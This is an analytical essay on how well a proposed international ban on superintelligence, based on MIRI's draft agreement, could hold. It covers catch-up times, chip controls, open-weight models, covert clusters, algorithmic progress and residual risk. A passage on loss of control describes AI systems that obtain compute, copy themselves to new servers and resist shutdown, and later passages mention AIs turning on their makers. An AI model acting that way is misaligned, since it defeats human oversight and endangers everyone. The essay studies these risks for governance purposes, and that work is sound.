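China's seven-month lag is only a rough guide to how long it would take to catch up if the United States stopped. A follower can copy the leader's published ideas and train on its models' answers, a practice called distillation, but that help would run out as the follower drew level. On the other hand, a one-sided American halt would leave thousands of researchers without frontier work, and some might take it up elsewhere. Six to nine months seems a reasonable range for China to reach the level at which the United States stopped, but its pace after that is less certain.

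The estimate of a couple of years for everyone else rests on much weaker evidence. All six companies that the Stanford report places in Arena's top tier are American or Chinese, which is consistent with a substantial gap behind them but does not measure it. A lack of chips cannot fully explain such a gap, because Epoch's figures show that about 18% of AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China, nearly twice China's share. That computing power is divided among many countries, and owning or hosting chips does not give a country a team that knows how to train a frontier model. Still, there are too many of these chips for members to ignore, and the ban would need to cover most of the countries that have them.

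### What a newcomer would need

| Input | Who controls the supply | Could members withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | Nvidia designs most of them; TSMC makes almost all, in a few plants | New ones, largely; chips already outside, no |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Yes, if South Korea and the United States join |
| Machines for making advanced chips | ASML is the only maker of the key lithography machines | Yes, if the Netherlands joins |
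| Electricity | Every country has some | Hardly |
| Experts | Perhaps hundreds of critical people, mostly at a few companies | In part |
| Model weights | A few companies hold the best; others publish theirs | Unreleased ones, if security holds; published ones, no |

The MIRI team concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies joined the ban, other countries would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right for at least several years. China has far more resources than most countries and has been trying to replicate every step of the supply chain, but its progress has been slow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

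Members would also need to stop outsiders from renting the computing hardware they cannot buy. The inspections of declared sites would help with this too, because they should catch a foreign customer trying to train a forbidden model there over the internet.

None of this affects the chips that outsiders already own. At the chip speed the draft assumes in setting its limits, 10,000 H100e could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling, in about 12 days. A country with a modest stock of chips could repeat work that was at the frontier a few years ago. Being denied new chips would hold the outsider back later, when it wanted to run thousands of experiments or train a much larger model than anyone had before. Its existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete, and it would struggle to replace them. But if it kept improving its algorithms and chip designs, it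 would need less hardware for the same result. MIRI thinks that in the extreme case such research could cancel out the coalition's advantage, though only after many years.

The American controls on chip sales to China are a discouraging precedent. DW (2026) describes how China went from as much as five years behind to a few months behind despite the curbs, with Chinese companies building many openly released models on "good enough" technology. But China is an unusually strong target, with a large research workforce, its own chip industry, and access to smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. A coalition that included China would be restraining weaker countries and would have closed some of those routes to chips. Still, the Chinese case suggests that export controls only slow a determined state, and a ban might have to last for decades.

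Electricity is a minor obstacle by comparison. Many countries could power a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and a state that builds one openly can connect it to the public grid.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can copy, run and alter them. Export controls cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already saved. Epoch AI (2026) reported in May that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap may be larger for particular skills. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

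An outsider could therefore skip the most expensive part of the work by downloading a model only months behind the frontier. It could then train the model further, which takes far less computing power. With 1,000 H100e, it would pass the MIRI draft's limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in about 28 hours.

Every country can already download a model near today's frontier, so the "couple of years" is much too long for obtaining one. It could be too short for moving beyond the frontier, because the outsider would have to make new discoveries with few chips and perhaps without the people who made the earlier ones. The outsider would also need chips to run the downloaded model, and MIRI argues that states without large numbers of them could not operate the best existing models at a competitive cost.

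The most worrying downloadable model would be one that can do AI research by itself. It would give outsiders some of the expertise that emigration restrictions are supposed to withhold, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that the wide spread of such systems would hurt many verification plans. A ban would at least stop the release of new models if it covered the companies that publish them. Many of those companies are Chinese, which is another reason China's membership matters so much. Outsiders could keep the models released before the ban, and those models will probably get better each month until it begins.

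### A wealthy criminal group

Relying on sanctions and diplomacy assumes the outsider is a government. A commenter on MIRI's post about covert projects asked how the agreement would stop a Latin American drug cartel. Cartels have a lot of money and an interest in unconventional weapons, and governments have failed to defeat them for good. The commenter argued that if everyone else had stopped, the chance of a decisive advantage would tempt a cartel. It could buy up AI chips that no longer had a lawful use and hire researchers the ban had put out of work.

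MIRI's author called this a non-trivial problem but disputed parts of it. The draft lets owners keep running existing models under monitoring, so chips could still be sold legally and would not pile up unused. Governments would crack down on smuggling as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction. Few people know how to build frontier AI, and those tempted to join a cartel would face strong disapproval from colleagues and measures like those governments use against terrorist recruitment.

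Rough figures support the reply. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 of them would cost about $310 million, excluding buildings and power. A very rich criminal organisation might be able to afford that, but its research would be slow. If the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, a group with 10,000 H100e would need about 100 years to do what an open effort with 100 million H100e could do in one year. If it rises with the cube root, the group would need about 22 years. It would also have to keep a data centre drawing around 10 megawatts running all that time, and moving a data centre after a raid would be harder than changing a smuggling route.

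The reply is weakest if a breakthrough makes computing power much less important, or if a government outside the ban protects the group. In the second case, the members are dealing with a non-signatory state and would have to put pressure on it. A cartel could do serious harm with existing models long before it built superintelligence, but that danger comes from AI that the ban permits.

### If export controls and sanctions fail

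MIRI hopes that few states would stay out for long. Members would get supervised access to the coalition's computing power, and poorer members would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials. A country that mainly wants to use AI would probably be better off joining.

A government that wants its own superintelligence is harder to persuade. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no government that understood the danger would go ahead, because its own leaders would die too. They accept that a reckless state might try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are badly wrong. Many leaders could still believe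 something similar without ignoring expert opinion, because most AI researchers in the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%.

Sanctions might not change that government's mind. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that defies it. Most countries imposed crippling sanctions, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them, without ever signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that even one such failure with superintelligence would be comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

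If sanctions failed and the outsider still had enough chips, its shortage of hardware and experts would only delay the project. Members could use that time to disrupt the project with cyberattacks or to seize or disable its hardware, as the MIRI draft allows. They might instead decide that the project was unstoppable and resume their own, which would end the ban even if the outsider never built superintelligence. Some advocates accept military force as a last resort, and Yudkowsky and Soares would accept even a war if the other state chose to escalate. Threatening force lowers the risk from superintelligence, but an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could itself cause a catastrophe.

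## Could permitted research and existing AI still lead to catastrophe?

Even if every state joined the ban and nobody cheated, AI could still become more dangerous, because the MIRI draft mainly caps training computation, and capability also depends on other things. Researchers could learn to train a better model with the same computation. Companies could find new uses for the models they already have, or run them longer on each problem. Somebody might also build a capable AI without deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind nearly all current systems. The draft restricts some of this work and permits the rest, but nobody has yet specified exactly where the line is.

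### How fast the required computation falls

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, to keep the same ability out of reach, the technical body would have to lower the ceiling from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in a little over four years, which is the amount the draft lets anyone use without reporting it. The largest permitted unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100 chips to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, but they are unsure whether anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

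An invented example gives a sense of the time involved. Sixteen H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, complete in one year

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose that building superintelligence with today's methods would take 10^28 FLOP. Nobody knows the real number, or whether more computation would be enough. On this assumption the cluster falls short by a factor of about 50,000. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, the cluster can meet it after

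t = ln(50,000) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

If research cuts the compute needed threefold each year, the wait is about ten years. If each threefold cut took three years instead, the wait would be about thirty. A run of this size would need approval under the draft, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster would be breaking the rules. At the faster pace, a developer who stayed within the 10^22 FLOP allowed without reporting would wait between 12 and 13 years, and one with permission to train up to 10^24 FLOP would wait about eight.

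The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an uncertainty range equivalent to an annual fall of between 1.8-fold and just over sixfold. It also reports similar rates from other kinds of evidence. The computation needed to classify images to a fixed standard halved about every nine months. Better algorithms alone cut the cost of running openly released models of a fixed ability 3.2-fold a year. Raw prices have fallen much faster, partly because of cheaper hardware and commercial decisions.

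Newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits trends to the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Unlike the 2024 study, this one includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. But it measures the computation needed to match abilities that earlier models already had, and no model has yet reached superintelligence.

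In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, so analysts fit trends to a handful of models, and developers can tune a model to the tests that analysts use. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made growth look up to nine times faster than it was.

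Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at once. A jump like that could leave inspectors little time to lower the limits.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments on small models show much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using each year's published designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, with at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found a similar rate, about 1.6-fold a year, with the data and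 model size held fixed.

One explanation is that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the changes they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested still gave a total reduction of less than a factor of 100, while the 2024 study implied a factor of 22,000 over the same period.

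The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended these trends to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, they could account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes become more valuable as the amount of computation grows.

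A simple equation shows why this matters for a ban. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability *C* to its training computation *F* by a straight line, which can be written as

C = *k* log F + *b*.

An innovation that raises *b* helps every developer equally, while one that raises *k* helps most where *F* is large. If most past progress came from raising *k*, a cap on *F* would deny developers much of the benefit of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help at all until someone has enough computing power to use them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on computation may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

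This is encouraging for advocates of a ban, but the evidence is thin. The experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls it heroic to extend the results as far as 10^23. They also leave out post-training, and Epoch AI points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Most importantly, the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is more than ten million times the computation used in these experiments. Developers would keep all the gains from existing methods except those that need runs above the ceiling. Progress under the ceiling would therefore probably be slower than the recent headline rates, but faster than in Patel and Han's tiny models.

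The choice of rate makes a great difference to the invented example:

| Fall in required computation each year | Origin of the rate | Years until 16 H100s suffice | Years at a third of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 24 | 72 |
| 3-fold | Rate used by Scher and colleagues | 10 | 30 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 5 | 14 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, newer estimate | 4 | 11 |

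### How much hardware past discoveries needed

Developers might make fewer discoveries if they had fewer chips to experiment on. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to work out how much computation its experiments had used and how powerful the hardware was.

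Many of the innovations required little computation. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. A member of MIRI's governance team found in the same data that about two-thirds of the innovations used hardware less powerful than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. The draft's limits on chips would therefore have blocked only about a third of the innovations, even with perfect enforcement.

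The transformer's inventors recognised a good idea at a scale far below the one where it helps most. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the 16 chips in the example could repeat in under two hours. Other ideas may be harder to spot. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could appear to bring only a modest gain in a small test, or even hurt performance, and still be valuable in a large one. Researchers without large clusters would tend to discard such a method.

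Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, so they miss failed attempts, much of the later work of confirming that an idea still helped in large models, and the private methods of closed companies. The computation used for a typical innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s, and a limit of 16 chips would block much more than a third of innovations.

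On the other hand, researchers used those chips because they had them. Barnett expects that people with fewer chips would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for improvements that suit small models. Those are the improvements that limits on computation are least able to contain. Barnett concludes that such limits have to be combined with legal restrictions on research, which seems right.

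### Approaches other than deep learning

The trends above all describe deep learning, but Scher and colleagues also consider evolutionary algorithms, systems modelled on the brain, and older methods in which programmers write the rules of reasoning by hand. None has yet caught up with machine learning. If one did, it would probably need far less computation, and a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would not be robust to such a breakthrough.

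There is no trend from which to estimate the chance that researchers will find much more efficient learning methods. The best argument that they could is that people learn from far less data than language models do, so such methods must exist. But this is weak evidence of how hard they are to find.

Restricting publication would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic wanted to keep advanced research secret and have American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it secretly. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, though better than publication.

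### How the research restrictions would work

Under the MIRI draft, a special division of the technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to stop, and could move the boundary as the science changed. Each state would punish violations and set up a secure channel for researchers who came across a forbidden result by accident.

For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would check the developer's code against a list of approved techniques. The list would cover all the major methods known when the agreement began, and an unlisted technique would be evidence of forbidden research. Nobody could then test a new algorithm in a large run on monitored chips, which is how many ideas are shown to work. Negotiators could extend the list to smaller runs.

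The list would do nothing about private clusters below the 16-chip limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even eight H100s. For organisations known to inspectors, Scher suggests having AI systems review their code, approving their research plans in advance, and testing their models for unexplained improvements.

Deterrence might matter more than detection. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, investors would withdraw and most researchers would obey the law, cutting the effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of effort, cutting effort to a tenth would slow progress to about a third of its former pace, which is the thirty-year case in the example. Cutting it to a hundredth would give nearly a century. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it depends heavily on whether people believe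 that governments will enforce the law.

The research restrictions also depend on people knowing what the law forbids. Soon after the draft appeared, a member of MIRI's team wrote that they did not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research that inspectors could apply. Scher later catalogued verification methods but deliberately left the question open. It will be hard to settle, partly because applied research is exempt, and a better way to train a chemistry model might also work for a general one. The draft's list of restricted work mentions methods for *training* general-purpose systems, while its commentary also covers methods for *running* them. A company that wrote software to help an existing model complete longer tasks could therefore reasonably think its work was either allowed or restricted.

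### Getting more from existing models

The draft lets owners of existing models continue inference (running a model without changing it) under monitoring, and sets no general limit on how much computation they use for it. At the speed and level of use in the example, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about seven hours to perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling for an entire training run.

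Using more computation for inference, which means running a trained model, can make the model more capable. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the main example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, though at a much higher running cost. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that governments may need to monitor inference if running models for longer could make them dangerous. If reaching that level of capability took a great many chips, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those. But the inspectors would have to examine what the models were doing, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

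Developers could also use existing models to teach smaller ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training computation. Under a ban, this technique could give models trained below the ceiling some of the abilities of today's largest models. It would more readily spread existing abilities to smaller machines than create new abilities.

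### If existing models can do AI research

When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They wanted the halt to begin before any model could, because otherwise the agreement would have to control inference as strictly as training.

That moment may already have passed. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but that AI could not yet develop its own successor without people. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced a more useful study in November after investigating Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities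 advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR concluded that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Cotra (2026) interprets the study in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the earlier pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

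These findings point to several weaknesses in the draft. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore use a downloaded model to do forbidden research with little risk of discovery. Earlier in 2026, the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, models as useful for research as those METR studied could be freely available in early 2027. Interviews with researchers and job offers in safer fields would not stop a model from doing this research.

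Deleting the models would not guarantee safety either, because copies could survive. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, so even a government that had destroyed every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival.

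How much such a model could achieve on a few chips is much less certain. Anthropic achieved its acceleration with skilled staff and an enormous supply of computing power. Automated researchers under a ban would still need to run experiments, and if most gains appear only at large scale, the cap would limit their progress. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining work could also limit progress, even with millions of virtual researchers.

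But some useful experiments are very small. The 16 chips in the example could complete about 20,000 runs a year at the largest size Patel and Han used. Patel and Han report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. If automation doubled the pace of progress on small clusters too, the ten years in the example would become five.

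Automation would make some checks easier because, as Scher points out, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. On declared chips, inspectors could screen the models' work for forbidden research, or allow only approved models to run. A ban adopted now would need such controls from the start, which the 2025 draft was designed to avoid. It would also need a way to deal with small clusters, and none of the available proposals has a convincing one.

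### Catastrophes short of superintelligence

An AI could cause a catastrophe without being smarter than people at every task. Scher and colleagues list several dangers from increasingly capable AI tools, including biological weapons, large cyberattacks, new incentives for a nuclear first strike, and surveillance that keeps a dictatorship in power. They think humanity could probably survive these, so most would not cause extinction or permanent loss of human control, but one of them still could.

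A ban aimed only at superintelligence would do little to reduce these dangers. Developers could keep building more capable systems as long as each one remained worse than people at something, so a system that was brilliant at biology and hacking but poor at other work would be legal. The MIRI draft does better because it stops the training of stronger general models, which would keep the danger from misuse closer to its present level and give defenders time to catch up. But it leaves today's models in circulation, and a group could adapt a downloaded model for an attack with a small amount of further training, without telling anyone.

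Loss of control does not require superintelligence either. Barnett considers systems that can obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist attempts to shut them down. Many of them might do little harm, but a dangerous one could be extremely hard to stop. Barnett cites a report in which the research organisation RAND considered stopping such a system by shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

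There are early signs of less dramatic misuse. Barnett cites a 2026 study in which Thomas Costello and colleagues found that language models can effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Barnett also cites a case, reported the same year, in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting its critics. Neither is close to a global catastrophe, but both involve existing AI, and a ban on superintelligence would not forbid the models or these uses of them. Governments would need separate laws against misuse, and better defences against attacks that today's models can already assist.

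## How large is the remaining risk in total, and how does it change over time?

The four routes combine into a single number, the residual risk. Nobody can measure it, but it has a simple structure:

residual risk ≈ (B × D) + O

B is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence despite the ban, including after the ban has collapsed. D is the chance that this superintelligence then causes a catastrophe. O is the chance of a catastrophe from other AI, such as an existing model that helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Adding B × D and O counts a few cases twice, but the error is small as long as both are small.

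A ban works mostly by lowering B. How large B is depends heavily on the period considered, because a ban that is very likely to hold this year may still be unlikely to hold for a generation.

### Three cases over 20 years

Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement might have to last for decades, so 20 years is a modest test. Suppose that the annual hazard of somebody building superintelligence starts at 0.5%. That figure is invented, and it has to cover all four routes. The chance that somebody has built superintelligence after *T* years is

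B = 1 − e^(−H),

where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. If the hazard stays constant, H is the starting hazard *h* times *T*. If it doubles smoothly every *d* years, H is *h* × (*d* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1), and if it halves every *d* years, the last bracket becomes (1 − 2^(−*T*/*d*)). Over 20 years, with *d* equal to five:

- Constant hazard: H = 0.005 × 20 = 0.10, so B is about 10%.
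- Hazard halves every five years: H = 0.005 × 7.21 × (1 − 1/16) = 0.034, so B is about 3%.
- Hazard doubles every five years: H = 0.005 × 7.21 × (16 − 1) = 0.54, so B is about 42%.

| Hazard, starting at 0.5% a year | After 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every five years | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Stays constant | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Doubles every five years | 3.5% | 10% | 42% | 90% |

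The cases barely differ at first. The chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the ban's first ten years is 90% in the worst case and 97% in the best. Governments that got through those years without superintelligence would therefore learn almost nothing about which case they were in, although the cases would differ greatly over the next twenty years.

Someone who doesn't know which of the three cases is right should not simply use the middle one. If all three are equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe over 20 years is their average, about 18%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the case in which the hazard doubles.

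The risk of catastrophe is B multiplied by D. If D is 20%, which is Yoshua Bengio's estimate for AI catastrophe in general, the risk in the three cases is about 0.7%, 2% and 8%. For someone who thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would be 90% likely to end in disaster, the risk is 3%, 9% and 38%.

Neither value of D was meant for a world with a ban. A secret or outlawed project would probably be more dangerous than an open one, because its developers would be in a hurry and could not ask outside experts to check their work, but it would also come later, after more years of alignment research. Those years may not help much. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought that a decade probably would not be enough if only humans did the research. He thought success within a few years was plausible with the help of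 a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as able as a human and thinking a hundred times faster. A ban that stops the training of stronger models also rules out that help. D might then fall only slowly, which makes it more important to keep B low for a long time.

If O, the risk from other AI, grows by only 0.1 percentage points a year, it reaches about 2% after 20 years. That is as large as the contribution from superintelligence in the constant case with D at 20%, and nearly three times its contribution in the halving case. The better a ban works against superintelligence, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from AI it permits.

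### What would push the yearly chance up or down

Hidden chips wear out, which should lower the hazard from covert projects, but better algorithms raise it. Suppose that half of a hidden stock fails every five years and is not replaced. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, each surviving chip can do the work of 243 original chips after five years, so the project can do about 120 times as much as at the start. Even at the slow rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, 1.57-fold a year, it can do nearly five times as much. The two effects roughly cancel out only if restrictions on research cut that slow rate to a third.

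The hazard would fall only if inspectors got better at finding hidden projects faster than the projects got better at using their chips. They might manage this for a while, because their tools and records would improve after the first years and some people who know how to train frontier models would move to other work.

The hazard could plausibly fall and then rise. If it halves every five years for a decade and then doubles every five years for another decade, the chance of catastrophe over those 20 years is about 5%. If the doubling continues for ten more years, the cumulative chance over all 30 years is about 15%.

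Smooth curves may also misrepresent what happens near the end. A project with a thousandth, or even a hundredth, of the computation it needs is almost harmless. The hazard from small clusters could stay close to zero for years and then jump over two or three years, as the computation needed comes within their reach.

Political support for a ban is harder to put into numbers. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider what would stop humanity from banning powerful AI, and most of the obstacles they describe would remain after a ban began. Governments and companies would still want the benefits, and many people might doubt the danger. The more deeply people build AI into their private lives and economies, the harder it becomes to resist developing it further. People could keep doing this under a ban that leaves today's models running.

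The three philosophers think that an accident is one of the more likely ways a ban could come about. A serious accident could convince people of the danger and give governments an obvious moment to act together. They point out that safety work can therefore prevent the accidents that would have led to a ban. A successful ban could weaken its own support in the same way. If it prevents every frightening incident, voters who were children when it began may see only its drawbacks. A near-disaster involving an existing model could renew support, but nobody can plan for an accident to be serious enough to persuade people and still be survivable.

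### How long would a ban hold?

Collapse is the route most likely to make 0.5% a year look too low. If a ban has a constant 0.5% chance of collapsing each year, it lasts 200 years on average. A ban whose collapse always led to superintelligence would need to last that long on average to stay within the 10% of the constant case, even if every state joined and nobody cheated. If the parties restored the ban after half of its collapses, it would need to last an average of 100 years before each collapse.

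| Average life of the ban | Chance of collapse within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 86% |
| 30 years | 49% |
| 100 years | 18% |
| 200 years | 10% |

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists several reasons not to delay superintelligence for too long, the first being that the agreement to delay it could collapse. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for about three decades. Russia suspended its participation in the last one, New START, in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme had been in operation for barely two years when the United States left it. Alexander expects that if the parties did nothing with an AI deal for fifty years, it would probably fail and leave everyone in the same position as before.

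These examples are suggestive, but they don't give a failure rate, because Alexander chose agreements that had failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has been in force since 1970. New START had a fixed term and ended when nobody replaced it, while the MIRI draft would continue until a party withdrew. The Iranian case may be more worrying for a ban, because a new president who disliked the agreement was enough to make it fail. A 20-year AI ban would have to survive at least four American presidential elections.

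An AI ban could still outlast START, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger the state that built it as well as its rivals. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says the chance of a country's own nuclear weapons exploding by accident is tiny, but thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on their makers under current conditions. But a leader who thought the alignment problem was solved would have more reason to leave an AI ban than to leave any nuclear treaty, because they would stand to gain much more.

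Alexander gives two more reasons. Covert projects would get closer to superintelligence every year, and ordinary progress in chips and algorithms could eventually let anyone train a dangerous AI on a few hidden machines. He thinks slowing that progress a little would require little sacrifice, but stopping it entirely might require authoritarian methods or slowing the whole economy.

Alexander's remaining reason concerns other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay, which a safe superintelligence might protect people from. The longer a delay lasts, the more the risk from AI falls and the more these other risks add up, until further delay does more harm than good. Alexander puts that point decades away, not centuries. These other risks are a drawback of a long ban, but they aren't part of the residual risk, which counts only catastrophes from AI.

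The AI Futures Project has the same worry about a full halt on AI progress, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the group's view that even a well-implemented version "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. If that means a 50% chance within ten years, the annual risk of collapse is about 7%, and the chance over 20 years is 75%. The group gives no calculation for its view and says it is uncertain. It is more sympathetic to versions of Plan S that are openly temporary from the start and use several quiet years to plan how to resume.

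If the ban collapsed, some of its benefits would remain. The world would have had more time for alignment research and for defences against misuse, and the parties might be able to reach a weaker agreement. But the race to superintelligence could also restart under worse conditions than before the ban.

### How fast a race could restart

The best-known argument that a collapse could leave the world worse off concerns computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates. While the fire is held there, the citizens build huge structures out of dry wood to help them study it. If the fire then gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

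The breakdown of a ban would become more dangerous over time mainly because chips would accumulate. Plan A would hold back software progress from about 2030 but let companies keep building data centres, because more computing power could help with safety research. Davidson calculates from the scenario's figures that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On these estimates, the explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 than if it had happened at the start, and about 600 times faster if the deal broke down in 2040.

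Part of this depends on how strongly research speed responds to computing power. A fivefold speedup for every tenfold increase in computing power means that speed rises with computing power to the power of 0.7. The table also gives the results if speed rises with the square root of computing power, for an intelligence explosion that would originally have taken a year.

| Computing power at the collapse, compared with the start | Five times faster for each tenfold increase | Square root |
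|---|---|---|
| Half | 19 months | 17 months |
| The same | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 4 months |
| 100 times (Plan A, 2033) | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 times (Plan A, 2040) | 14 hours | 4 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A reader who commented on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that computing power is not the only input to research. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't shorten it, and fitting a year of progress into a day would mean finding a way around nearly every such delay on the first attempt. That seems right, and it makes weeks or months more plausible than hours. A few weeks would still leave governments very little time to respond.

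The more strongly research speed depends on computing power, the less dangerous covert projects are, but the more dangerous it is if the ban collapses after the world has built many new chips. If research speed rises with computing power to the power 0.7, a covert project with 500,000 H100e needs about 40 years to do what an open effort with 100 million does in one. If it rises only with the square root of computing power, the covert project needs about 14 years.

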